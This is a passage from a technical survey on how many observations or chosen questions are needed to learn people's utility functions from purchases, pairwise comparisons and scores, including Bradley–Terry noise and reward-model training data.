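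Balcan and colleagues' summary has a question mark for piecewise-linear utilities learned from stated values. Their appendix supplies the missing result for known segment lengths by splitting goods in the same way. For unknown lengths, a counting argument again gives about κd/ε. Once we know the segment in which each quantity ends, a stated value is a simple polynomial in the slopes and lengths, and the number of distinct patterns such polynomials can produce grows slowly enough to give this bound. As with choices, the argument doesn't give a fast way to find a utility function that fits the observations.

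Every row of the table has a fast algorithm. More recent work doesn't seem to have changed the entries for choices. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) still cite the 2014 bounds for the linear, piecewise-linear and CES classes.

### When bundles are not exact

These counts depend on how much information each bundle contains. A linear shopper's quantities reveal little more than how she ranks the goods by value per dollar, whereas a Leontief shopper's quantities equal her weights, up to scale, to as many decimal places as the receipt shows.

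If the quantities in the punch maker's purchase are rounded, so that each is accurate only to within 0.01, syrup's weight could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.22. The learner will then almost never forecast her purchases exactly, so the analyst has to accept approximate forecasts. But a 1% error in the observed ratio of two ingredients causes only a 1% error in the forecast ratio. The same is true of interior CES purchases if the exponent is known.

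Random errors in the recorded quantities are also manageable if they average out to zero. Gauthier and colleagues note that even the broad class of smooth demand functions is still learnable if the errors have finite variance. But reducing the typical error to a tenth by averaging takes about 100 times as many observations.

If 5% of the punch maker's purchases are for somebody else's recipe, a learner that relies on one receipt will be wrong about her 5% of the time. When quantities are exact, the learner can easily reduce this error by waiting until two receipts show the same proportions. Three receipts include at least two of her own with probability 99.3%, and other people's recipes are unlikely to match each other. Waiting for a match doesn't help if her own tastes vary from one purchase to the next, since each bundle then reflects only that day's values. *Learning from Stochastically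 Revealed Preference* (2022) studies linear utilities whose values vary in this way and looks for conditions on prices and budgets that let a learner recover the distribution of values.

The one-receipt result also fails when several people's purchases are added together, because the total for two recipes can look just like the purchases for a third. Bei, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Market Parameters using Aggregate Demand Queries*, show how a seller who chooses the prices can still recover every Leontief buyer's utility function and budget from total demand alone. Their method uses 2n³d + 1 price lists for n buyers and d goods, or 20,001 for ten buyers and ten goods. They note that Balcan and colleagues' passive method doesn't apply to such totals.

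The largest loss of information comes from replacing purchases with yes-or-no answers. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) caution in *Recovering utility* that results about purchases don't carry over to choices between two options, which are common in experiments. If we offer the punch maker one bundle that is short of syrup and another that is short of juice, her choice shows only whether the ratio of the syrup and juice weights is above or below a cutoff. Each answer gives at most one bit, so with ten ingredients, narrowing each of the nine unknown ratios to one of 128 values takes at least 63 answers, even with perfectly chosen questions. With random pairs, the number of comparisons needed to predict her choices is again proportional to d/ε, up to logarithmic factors, and a Leontief utility is no easier to learn than a linear one.

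## Choosing the questions yourself

Most of the counts so far are for a passive learner, who has to wait for informative prices or pairs to turn up. A shop that sets its own prices, or a developer who decides which two answers a person compares, is an active learner and can aim each question at what is still unknown. For active learners, the equivalent of sample complexity is query complexity, the smallest number of chosen questions that is sure to identify the utility function, either exactly or to a stated accuracy. If people never make mistakes, there is no failure probability δ, because the result doesn't depend on chance.

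### Binary search over prices

Balcan and colleagues learn a linear utility by comparing each good with good 1. The learner makes all the other goods so expensive that the shopper ignores them, and gives her only enough money to buy a little of either remaining good. She spends it on whichever gives her more utility per dollar. If coffee costs $1 an ounce, she buys tea when tea's price per ounce is below the ratio of its value to coffee's, and coffee when tea's price is above that ratio.

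Suppose that ratio is 0.7, and the learner knows only that it is between 0 and 1. Each question sets the price of tea at the middle of the remaining range:

| Question | Price of tea | She buys | The ratio is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | Tea | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | $0.75 | Coffee | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 3 | $0.625 | Tea | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 4 | $0.6875 | Tea | 0.6875 and 0.75 |
| 5 | $0.71875 | Coffee | 0.6875 and 0.71875 |
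| 6 | $0.703125 | Coffee | 0.6875 and 0.703125 |

If the learner also knows that both values are whole numbers from 1 to 10, the ratio must be 7/10, because no other ratio of such numbers is left in the range. Any two different ratios of this kind are at least 1/90 apart, so seven questions are always enough.

If future price ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, five questions bring the error rate below 5% and seven bring it below 1%. A learner who sees random prices needs about 60 observations to reach the first rate and about 300 to reach the second, and even then there is a 5% chance that the error rate is higher. So few questions are enough only if the learner sees each answer before choosing the next question. A learner who had to choose all the prices in advance would need 127 to narrow the range as far as seven questions asked one at a time.

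With d goods there are d − 1 ratios to find. If the values are whole numbers that take at most b bits to write, each ratio takes at most 3b questions, since the range starts no wider than 2^b and different ratios are more than 2^(−2b) apart. Ten goods with 7-bit values therefore take at most 189 questions. The learner then knows the values exactly, whereas 600 random purchases guarantee, with 95% confidence, only that 95% of forecasts will be right. If she never pays for something she doesn't want, one extra purchase with enough money for everything shows which goods are worth nothing to her. Balcan and colleagues also allow fractional values, which changes the constant but not the growth rate, O(bd).

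Active learning can also find both the slopes and the lengths of the segments in a separable piecewise-linear utility, which was difficult with passive data. Consider the shopper who values the first 4 ounces of coffee at 3 each and later ounces at 1, and the first 4 ounces of tea at 2 each and later ounces at 0.8. If the budget is too small to finish any segment, a binary search over prices finds the ratio of tea's first slope to coffee's, which is 2/3.

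The learner then prices tea at just under two-thirds of the price of coffee. Her first 4 ounces of tea are now a slightly better buy than coffee, and coffee is a much better buy than any further tea. As her budget rises, she buys only tea until she has 4 ounces and then starts on coffee. A binary search over budgets finds where she switches, which gives the length of the segment. To find the next slope, the learner gives her enough money for those 4 ounces and a little more. Each segment takes at most two searches, so the total is O(bκd) questions. Ten goods with three segments each take about 50 searches.

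### Two purchases for a constant-elasticity utility

A CES shopper reveals much more with each purchase. In the previous section, one purchase of 0.1 units of tea and 0.4 of coffee was consistent with any exponent ρ, and different exponents gave very different forecasts. A learner who sets the prices can determine ρ from one more purchase.

Tea and coffee both cost $1 in the first purchase, and the shopper had $0.50. The learner now doubles the price of coffee and gives her $0.50 again, and she buys 1/6 of a unit of each. For the two purchases, the previous section's formula for the ratio of her coffee weight to her tea weight gives

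- 1 × (0.4/0.1)^(1−ρ) = 4^(1−ρ), and
- 2 × 1^(1−ρ) = 2.

Both expressions describe the same ratio, so 4^(1−ρ) = 2 and ρ is 0.5. Her coffee weight is twice her tea weight, so the weights are 1/3 for tea and 2/3 for coffee.

Two purchases are enough for any number of goods, as long as the budget is too small to buy a full unit of any of them. But the method needs precise receipts. With quantities rounded to two decimal places, the exponent in this example could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.53.

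### Choosing pairs to compare

A similar search works for pairwise comparisons. When an AI assistant's answers differ only in accuracy and warmth, each choice shows whether a person's weight on accuracy, v, is above or below a cutoff. The learner can set the cutoff to any value c by offering one answer that is more accurate than the other by 1 − c and less warm by c. If v is 0.7, the person's choices follow the same sequence as the tea and coffee purchases in the table.

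Ge and colleagues extend this to d features. Since the weights sum to 1, they can vary in d − 1 independent directions. The learner takes one direction at a time and keeps choosing pairs that split the remaining range of weights in half. It moves on when the range in that direction is no wider than 2ε/√(d − 1), where ε is now the distance allowed between the learned weights and the true ones. At the end, the true weights lie in a box whose corners are at most ε from its center, and the center is the estimate. The number of questions is

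O(d log(√d/ε)).

With 10 features and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 83 comparisons if the constant is one and the logarithm has base 2. Following the procedure step by step gives 72, because the range in each of the nine directions starts at most √2 wide and has to shrink to 0.0067, which takes eight halvings. A passive learner may never recover the weights, however many comparisons it sees.

Choosing better pairs could lower the number of questions, but not by much. After q yes-or-no answers, the learner can give at most 2^q different estimates, and every possible set of weights must be within 0.01 of one of them. Dividing the volume of the space of weights by the volume of a ball of radius 0.01 shows that the learner needs at least 42 questions.

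These counts are for people who never err. For people who do, Ge and colleagues have the learner repeat each question many times and use the majority answer. If the answers split almost evenly, the learner concludes that the true weights are close to the cutoff and moves on to the next direction.

Each question may need millions of repetitions. Near the end of the search, the two options differ in utility by only about 0.003. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person then picks the better one 50.08% of the time, so the bound requires about 42 million repetitions of each question for 95% confidence overall. The number is so large partly because utilities here run only from 0 to 1, which makes even the clearest choices quite random. Multiplying every utility by 100 lowers the number of repetitions to about 4,250. Majority voting also assumes that errors are independent, but a person who remembers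 her last answer will probably repeat it.

Marketing researchers have used a related approach, the polyhedral method, since the early 2000s. It tracks the region of weights that fit a customer's answers, and picks each new pair to cut that region roughly in half across its longest axis. It works well in practice, but successive cuts can be almost parallel, and nobody had proved that the region always shrinks to a point.

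Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) prove this in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* for a modified version in which the learner chooses the cuts first and then constructs pairs to match. In each round, the learner finds the smallest ball that contains the region and makes d − 1 cuts through its center, all at right angles to each other. They prove that each round multiplies the radius of the ball by at most √(1 − 1/(d − 1)).

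For 10 features and an error of 0.01, their formula allows for up to 801 questions, far more than the 72 needed to search one direction at a time. But the formula is pessimistic. In one of their tests with two unknowns, four questions cut the radius to a quarter, while the theorem guaranteed only that it would halve. Working on all directions in every round is also better for a survey that may end early, because after 30 questions the one-direction-at-a-time search would have finished only three of the nine.

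### Buyers who want only a few goods, and crowds of buyers

With many goods, a learner can often ask about several at once. Zhang and Conitzer (2020), in *Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent*, study a buyer who wants at most k of d goods and has no fixed budget. She takes the k goods whose values exceed their prices by the most, or fewer if fewer are worth their price. Each value is a whole number from 0 to W. The number of price lists needed to learn all the values is about

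d log W/(k log(d/k)) + d/k,

leaving out lower-order terms.

For 100 goods worth up to $1,000 each, a separate binary search for every good would take about 1,000 price lists. The formula gives 250 lists if she wants one good and 40 if she wants ten. If she wants at least half of the goods, the learner can split them into two groups and search within each group in parallel, which takes about 20 lists.

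When a buyer wants only one good, Zhang and Conitzer's method first finds the value of one good by ordinary binary search, then always offers it slightly below that value. It prices every other good near the top of its remaining range, about 5% of the way down when there are 100 goods. If she buys the discounted good, the learner can rule out the top 5% of every other good's range. If she buys another good instead, its value must lie in the top 5% of its range. The learner makes good progress either way, because it learns a little about many goods or a lot about one. Pricing every good at the middle of its range would work poorly, because if she bought good 7, the learner would find out something about that good but very little about the other 99.

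They also prove that both terms in the formula are necessary. The number of ways to pick k goods out of d limits each purchase to about k log(d/k) bits of information, and the learner needs d log W bits in total. The d/k term comes from a buyer who values every good at $1 except one, which is worthless to her. She may have to buy nearly all the others, k at a time, before the learner can tell which one it is.

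Learning is harder for a shop that sees only total sales, but Bei and colleagues show that it can still learn the values and budgets of n buyers with linear utilities, using O(n²d + ndb) price lists. As the price of tea rises, total spending on tea drops each time a buyer switches to another good, so the shop can find all the buyers' value ratios for each good by binary search. It then has to work out which ratios belong to the same buyer.

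With ten ratios for each of nine goods, there are a billion possible combinations. The learner avoids testing them all by adding one good at a time and keeping only the combinations that belong to buyers with money to spend. There are never more than n of these. The learner can't tell whether a combination belongs to one buyer or to several with identical tastes, because their total purchases would be the same.

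### Scores instead of choices

A learner can also ask for an option's value as a number, instead of asking which option is better. Balcan and colleagues count d such questions to learn a linear utility over d goods, so ten goods with 7-bit values need 10 questions instead of 189. Exact purchases can still reveal more than stated values, as they did for Leontief utilities. Learning a CES utility takes a number of stated values proportional to d, but only two purchases.

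Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, claim a large saving of this kind for training language models. They generate K = 8 solutions to each of 450 mathematics problems, and another language model scores each solution between 0 and 1. According to their theorem, learning from scores takes fewer observations than learning from binary comparisons by a factor of K log K, or about 24 for eight solutions.

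Most of that factor comes from a wasteful way of choosing pairs. The proof assumes that the learner draws pairs at random, with repeats, until every pair has come up. A learner that wants to rank eight solutions has better options:

| Method | Judgments needed to rank eight solutions |
|---|---|
| Random pairs until every pair has come up | 110 on average |
| Every pair once | 28 |
| Pairs chosen one at a time by the best sorting method | At most 16 |
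| A score for each solution | 8 |

Scores halve the data needed compared with well-chosen pairs. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that sorting needs only about K log K comparisons, but object that it requires reliable answers and a pause after each one, while developers usually collect comparisons in batches. The objection to sorting is fair, but developers can leave repeated comparisons out of a batch too. The theorem also assumes the scores are exact, and their advantage disappears when most of the data goes toward learning a complicated reward function instead of ranking particular solutions.

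Their experiments found a much smaller saving. They trained models on different fractions of the data and measured how well each predicted new comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the results were:

| Share of the data | Binary labels | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 46.8% | 45.6% |
| 50% | 50.7% | 52.6% |
| 75% | 53.9% | 56.1% |
| 100% | 56.4% | 58.9% |

Scores did slightly worse than binary labels when data was scarce. Three-quarters of the data with scores worked nearly as well as all of it with binary labels, so scores reduced the data needed by a little under a quarter. Two other models showed the same pattern. Because the scores came from a language model, we can't infer from this experiment how much developers would save by asking people for scores.

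Mohsin and colleagues also report using 5,830 training pairs instead of the 12,600 needed to compare every pair of the eight solutions to each problem, a reduction by a factor of 2.16. The reduction came mainly from selecting pairs. In the first stage of training, they compared only the best solution to each problem with the other seven, which takes at most 7 pairs per problem instead of 28. But they needed the scores to know which solution was best.

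### Questions people can't judge

The guarantees for active learning assume that the learner can ask any question. Setting a price of $0.703125 is easy, but finding two answers that differ by exactly the right amounts in accuracy and warmth is hard. Ge and colleagues assume that the learner can construct an option with any combination of features. They note the common objection that such artificial questions make no sense to people, but reply that researchers have generated informative artificial examples for tasks such as text classification. This is only weak evidence that people could compare such examples reliably.

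Wei and colleagues point out that a comparison depends only on the differences between the options, so the learner has some freedom in choosing which options to show. Instead of asking someone to compare products with scores of (7.3, 4.8, 6.1) and (6.3, 5.8, 6.1), the learner could ask about (5, 3, 4) and (4, 4, 4), and the choice would reveal the same thing. The second pair is easier to judge, though the first may look more like real products.

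Their method for learning a curved utility function for money can't be simplified as much. People choose between gambles, which get more complicated as the estimate gets more precise. In one simulation that took 100 questions, the last gambles had up to 12 possible payoffs each. The simulated person answered every question without error, but a real person would probably make mistakes.

Even simple questions get harder to answer as the search goes on. By the sixth question in the tea and coffee example, the two goods differ in utility per dollar by less than half a percent. A search that halves the range each time soon reaches choices the person hardly cares about and is most likely to get wrong. One wrong answer can send the search into the wrong half of the range, and the search stays there unless the learner checks earlier answers.

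### Strategic answers

People may also answer dishonestly if they know how the learner will use their answers. Suppose a shop sells one item a week to a customer who values it at $7, and searches for her value between $0 and $10. If she answers honestly, she buys at $5, refuses at $7.50 and buys at $6.25, and the price then settles near $7. If she instead refuses at $5 and $2.50 and buys at $1.25, the price settles near $1.25. Her total gain after three weeks is then $5.75, compared with $2.75 for honest answers, and she keeps saving nearly $6 a week.

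The shop has learned the wrong value, and more questions of the same kind won't correct it. A passive learner is less likely to be misled, because one week's purchase doesn't affect the next week's price. But a customer who expects the shop to use its records to set prices later still has a reason to mislead it.

Zhang and Conitzer note that Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) pricing removes the incentive to lie. Each buyer pays the loss that her purchase imposes on the other buyers, an amount that doesn't depend on her own stated values, so honesty is her best policy as long as the others are honest too. VCG pricing doesn't help a shop with a single customer, because she imposes no loss on anyone and would pay nothing.

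The same problem arises in laboratory experiments, where researchers pay subjects according to their choices. In *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2020), Federico Echenique and Siddharth Prasad consider subjects who give false answers to steer the experiment toward more profitable questions. To learn what people believe about uncertain events, they propose a method based on scoring rules, which are payments that reward honest reports. For this task, the method needs only slightly more questions than fast methods that ignore strategic behavior.

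## Allowing for noisy and inconsistent choices

Most of the counts so far assume that people never make mistakes. If a shopper accidentally buys the wrong good even once, there may be no list of values that fits her record, in which case the linear program has no solution and the compression argument no longer applies. A method that allows for mistakes needs more data, and how much more depends on its assumptions about them.

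### How consistent people are

Economists measure inconsistency with budget experiments. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 budgets each. Each budget was a line on a graph, and the participant divided money between a blue account and a red one by picking a point on the line. The computer then chose an account at random, with equal odds, and the participant could earn only the money in that account. The slope of the line set the price of money in one account relative to the other, so each choice was like buying two goods.

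The usual measure is the critical cost efficiency index, which Afriat proposed in 1972. It relaxes GARP by counting one bundle as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most a fraction e of what the person spent. The index is the largest e at which the person's choices satisfy the relaxed condition. For example, the shopper who bought mostly the expensive good on Monday and Tuesday spent $9 each day when the other day's bundle would have cost $6. Her choices satisfy the condition once e falls to 6/9, so her index is 0.67.

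Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, ran a similar experiment with 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain and also calculated the index from the same people's purchases of meat and vegetables.

| Choices | Number per person | Average index | People with no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch adults, experiment | 25 | 0.881 | 22.8% |
| Chinese customers, experiment | 22 | 0.941 | 28.2% |
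| The same customers, supermarket | 24 months | 0.946 | 15.5% |

Most people therefore violate GARP, but their choices are much more consistent than random choices would be. Choi and colleagues report that simulated participants who chose at random from the Dutch budgets averaged 0.659.

A person can score high on the index and still choose badly. A participant who puts everything in the blue account every time satisfies GARP, even when red is cheaper and just as likely to pay. To detect such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts swapped, and recalculated the index. The Dutch average fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

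The index is also a poor guide to how noisy a person's other choices will be. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between their customers' scores in the experiment and in the supermarket. *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency* reports a correlation of −0.03 between people's scores on two sets of choices in the same study. One reason is that the index depends only on the worst violation, so a single slip can determine it. Still, Choi and colleagues found that an index one standard deviation higher went with 15–19% more household wealth, which suggests that it captures some general ability.

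The Houtman–Maks index, the largest share of a person's choices that satisfies GARP, did better in that study, with a correlation of 0.30. It is also more informative for a learner, because an index of 90% means that no increasing utility function can explain more than 90% of the recorded choices, and the best function in a narrower class may explain fewer.

### Learning without a perfect fit

Agnostic learning doesn't assume that any member of the class fits. The learner's target is an error rate at most ε above that of the best member. If the best possible weights mispredict 20% of a person's choices and ε is 5%, the learner may mispredict up to 25%. For pairwise comparisons of options with d features, this takes

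N = O((d + log(1/δ))/ε²)

observations, and no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. With 10 features and ε and δ both at 5%, the count rises from 260 to about 5,200, again leaving out the constants.

The square appears because the learner has to compare error rates. If some set of weights predicts every choice correctly, the learner can rule out a candidate after one wrong forecast. But if every candidate makes mistakes, the learner has to distinguish, for example, one that errs 20% of the time from one that errs 25% of the time. As in an opinion poll, halving the margin of error takes four times as many observations.

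Stronger assumptions about the mistakes bring the count back down. The table uses 10 features and ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

| Assumption | Formula | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε | 260 |
| Every answer has the same 10% chance of being wrong (η = 0.1) | (d + ln(1/δ))/(ε(1 − 2η)²) | 410 |
| The best weights mispredict 5% of choices (ν = 0.05) | (d + ln(1/δ))(ν + ε)/ε² | 520 |
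| None | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² | 5,200 |

In the first two rows, an error means a mismatch with the person's true preferences, and in the last two it means a mismatch with the choices she actually makes, including her mistakes.

Even with enough data, a computer may not be able to find good weights. In 2006, Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra, and independently Vitaly Feldman and colleagues, proved that when some halfspace fits 99% of the observations, finding one that fits just 51% is still NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it in a reasonable time on every dataset. Amit Daniely showed in 2016 that letting the learner predict with another kind of rule doesn't help, under a widely used assumption about how hard certain random logic problems are.

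These results concern worst-case data with many features. With two features, 5,200 comparisons divide the range of possible weights at no more than 5,200 points, and a program can try one weight in each gap. With ten features, a program that tried every boundary through nine of the observed differences would have to check nearly 10²⁸ of them. In practice, analysts avoid the problem by assuming a formula for the mistakes that makes the best weights easy to compute.

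### The Bradley–Terry model

The most common formula is the Bradley–Terry model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If option A has g more utility than option B, a person chooses A with probability

1/(1 + e^(−g)).

So the odds of choosing A are e^g to 1, and mistakes become rarer as the gap g grows. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, which gives utility a natural scale that can't be inferred from error-free choices.

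One way to correct for these mistakes is to repeat each question and take the majority answer, which requires observing more choices. If the person picks the better option with probability p > ½ and the answers are independent, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the majority of T answers is wrong with probability at most e^(−2T(p − ½)²). This bound is at most 5% when T ≥ ln 20/(2(p − ½)²).

| Utility gap | Chance of picking the better option | Repeats by Hoeffding's bound | Repeats actually needed |
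|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 28 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2,400 | 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 240,000 | 108,000 |

The last column, calculated from the binomial distribution, shows that the bound is too high by a factor of two or more. In both columns, when the gap is small, a gap one-tenth the size needs about 100 times as many answers.

### Near-ties

Because near-ties take so many answers, data consisting only of near-ties is very hard to learn from, as Ge and colleagues prove. They count a forecast as correct if it matches the person's true preference. For any noise that, like Bradley–Terry noise, approaches a coin flip as the utility gap shrinks, they construct data on which the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with 1/ε.

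In this construction, every observation is of the same pair, and the person picks the better option with probability ½ + e^(−1/ε). When ε is 5%, that is two billionths more than a half. The proof gives a lower bound of around e^20, or 485 million comparisons. The true number is closer to the square of that, since detecting a bias of t in a coin takes about 1/t² tosses. The argument also proves a stronger result than the one stated. The two options could be even closer, so for any number of comparisons there is a pair for which that number is too few.

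This result is consistent with the agnostic count of 5,200, which is only enough to guarantee predicting the person's actual answers almost as well as possible. When her answers are nearly coin flips, any forecast meets that standard.

Ranking this pair wrongly hardly matters if the learner will only ever choose between the same two options. When the utility gap is near zero, the probability of the person choosing the better option exceeds a half by about a quarter of the gap. The gap here is therefore about eight billionths on a scale from 0 to 1, and the person loses only that much from a wrong choice.

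The errors become serious when the learned utility is applied to options that differ more. Suppose a developer collects comparisons only between nearly identical drafts, which differ in accuracy and warmth by a millionth of (0.5, −0.4). The developer can't tell from these comparisons whether a person's weights are (0.7, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.7). If the system later has to choose between two answers that differ by the full (0.5, −0.4), a much larger difference than the comparisons covered, a person with weights (0.7, 0.3) loses 0.23 in utility when it picks the wrong one.

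Ge and colleagues also give conditions that rule such data out:

- **Few near-ties:** the share of pairs on which the person's answers are within t of a coin flip is at most A × t^(α/(1−α)), for some constants A and α. This is called the Tsybakov noise condition.
- **Well-spread options:** the distribution of the pairs' features has no sharp peaks, covers the region around its center, and has tails that shrink exponentially.

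Under these conditions, a fast algorithm predicts true preferences with a number of comparisons that grows only as a power of d/ε, so the computational obstacle is also removed. However, the theorem doesn't specify the power, so it can't be used to decide how many comparisons to collect.

If utility gaps are spread evenly between −1 and 1, only 5% of pairs have a gap smaller than 0.05 in either direction. A learner that is allowed a 5% error rate can therefore rank all of those pairs wrongly, as long as it ranks the rest correctly.

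### What the noise reveals

A learner can also combine answers about many different pairs, because they all depend on the same weights. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for weights fitted by maximum likelihood when the Bradley–Terry model holds. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√((ŵ − w)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w)) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²N)),

where ŵ is the fitted weights, w the true ones, and C a constant. Σ is the data's covariance matrix, which averages the products of the feature differences over all the observed pairs. The left side is the typical error in the learned utility gap (more precisely, the root mean square error) over those pairs.

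The factor γ is 1/(2 + e^G + e^(−G)), where G is the largest possible utility gap. It equals 0.20 when G is 1 but only 0.007 when G is 5. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to 1/γ². Large gaps are hard to measure because the answers barely change as the gap grows. A person picks the better option 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.8% of the time when it is 6.

The bound is higher than necessary for large samples, where standard statistical theory gives γ in place of γ². With γ, measuring gaps to within 0.1 with 10 features takes at most about 5,100 comparisons when G is 1 and 150,000 when G is 5.

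As with error-free answers, a small error on the observed pairs doesn't guarantee accurate weights. Ge and colleagues note that the bound on this error also bounds the error in the weights if the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is not too small. This eigenvalue measures how much the pairs vary in the direction where they vary least.

This is compatible with their theorem that a passive learner may never recover the weights from error-free answers. In that proof, everybody chose the second answer in every pair. With noise, people sometimes make mistakes, and how often they do so shows how large the utility gap is. On the pair with a difference of (0.2, 0.5), a person who cares only about accuracy has a utility gap of 0.2 and, under the Bradley–Terry model, picks the second answer 55% of the time. A person who cares only about warmth has a gap of 0.5 and picks it 62% of the time. About 500 answers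 about this one pair are enough to tell them apart with 95% confidence, whereas ten million error-free answers would not be.

All of this information depends on the assumed formula. If the person who cares only about accuracy were 2.5 times as careful, a gap of 0.2 would affect her choices as much as a gap of 0.5 does in the model. She would then pick the second answer 62% of the time, just like the person who cares only about warmth, and the learner would conclude that she cares only about warmth. More varied pairs would reveal the mistake. With the differences reversed to (0.5, 0.2), she would pick the second answer 78% of the time, while the person who cares only about warmth would pick it 55% of the time.

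Varied pairs therefore protect against a wrong guess about how careful people are, but the learner must still assume the shape of the curve that links utility gaps to choice probabilities. Ge and colleagues extend the bound to a broader family of curves, but the learner must know which curve applies.

Some developers ask people to rank several answers at once. For InstructGPT, an early assistant, OpenAI split each ranking of K answers into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to them. Zhu and colleagues show that this works, but that fitting the probability of the whole ranking gives more precise weights in large samples.

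### When the Bradley–Terry model is false

The Bradley–Terry model requires that if people choose A over B with odds of 2 to 1, and B over C with odds of 3 to 1, they choose A over C with odds of 6 to 1. Real choices may not follow this pattern. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a fitted model means when they don't.

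They start with the data rather than a utility function, taking for each pair of answers to a request the fraction of cases in which the first answer won. They prove that the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce these fractions exactly if the chosen and rejected answers are independent of each other, given the request. This happens, for example, if a developer has a strong model write all the chosen answers and a weak model write all the rejected ones. An answer's fitted score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the strong model's probability of writing it to the weak model's, which may not match what people want. If somebody instead edits each rejected answer to produce the chosen one, the two answers are not independent, and the Bradley–Terry model may not fit.

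When no Bradley–Terry model fits, maximum likelihood finds the one with the smallest average KL divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result therefore depends on which pairs the developer collects.

When preferences form a cycle, the fitted scores can depend heavily on how often each pair is compared. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the fitted model gives all three options the same score. If the A–B and B–C comparisons are each ten times as common as the C–A ones, the model ranks A first and C last. It then predicts that people will choose A over C 78% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not correct this error.

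Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on simulated preferences among 16 items. They first simulated choices that followed a Bradley–Terry model, then altered the choice probabilities so that no such model fit exactly but the closest one had the same scores as before. The table shows the typical error in the learned scores, which ranged from −1 to 1, and the average error in the predicted choice probabilities, in percentage points.

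| Comparisons | Score error, model true | Score error, model false | Probability error, model true | Probability error, model false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 512 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

The scores approach their target about equally well in both versions, so a developer who checked only whether they stabilized with more data would see no sign that the model was false. The error in the predicted probabilities, however, remains much larger when the model is false. Comparing those probabilities with observed frequencies is therefore a better check, but it requires several answers about the same pair, which many datasets don't have.

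### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues also study what makes some comparison data more useful than others. They find that accuracy, measured as the share of test pairs that the learned scores rank correctly, depends on two properties.

The margin of a pair is the true difference in utility between its two options. The learner ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin itself, so it can make larger errors on pairs with larger margins and still rank them correctly.

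Connectivity, λ, measures how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in the test. For any two candidate utility functions, we can divide how much they disagree about the training pairs by how much they disagree about the test options. λ is the smallest value of this ratio. If it is close to zero, two candidates can look the same in training and still score the test options very differently. For example, if people compare comedies with comedies and dramas with dramas but never a comedy with a drama, the learner can't tell how the two groups rank against each other, and λ is zero. For linear utilities, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which also determines how well the learner can recover the weights.

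When the true scores belong to the class, their theorem guarantees, for any k above 0 and with probability at least 1 − δ, an accuracy of at least

(share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × (complexity of the class)/(k²λ),

where D is a constant and the complexity term shrinks as data accumulate. The guarantee covers neural networks as well as linear utilities. That generality has a cost, since the squared error in the learned gaps shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for a typical class, compared with 1/N in the bound of Zhu and colleagues.

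In simulations, spacing the true scores evenly without changing their order made them easier to learn when data was scarce. Connectivity was low when the rejected items were mostly very bad or mostly very good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

Pukdee and colleagues then trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. Each model was a linear function of features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset, after replacing its labels with those from a stronger reward model.

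| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety, which may explain why they cover the general-purpose test poorly. Training on SHP gave better accuracy than training on either, despite SHP's smaller margins. UltraFeedback had the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity, and training on it gave the best accuracy.

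The pattern fits the theory, but four datasets are weak evidence for a theory with two explanatory factors. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because it matched the test. PKU-SafeRLHF was slightly worse than HH-RLHF on both factors but slightly more accurate, though that difference could be due to chance. The margins in the table come from the learned scores, since nobody knows the true ones. Still, the experiment shows that the source of the comparisons can matter a great deal, since equal numbers of pairs from different datasets gave accuracies eight percentage points apart.

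### Pairs made from the best of several answers

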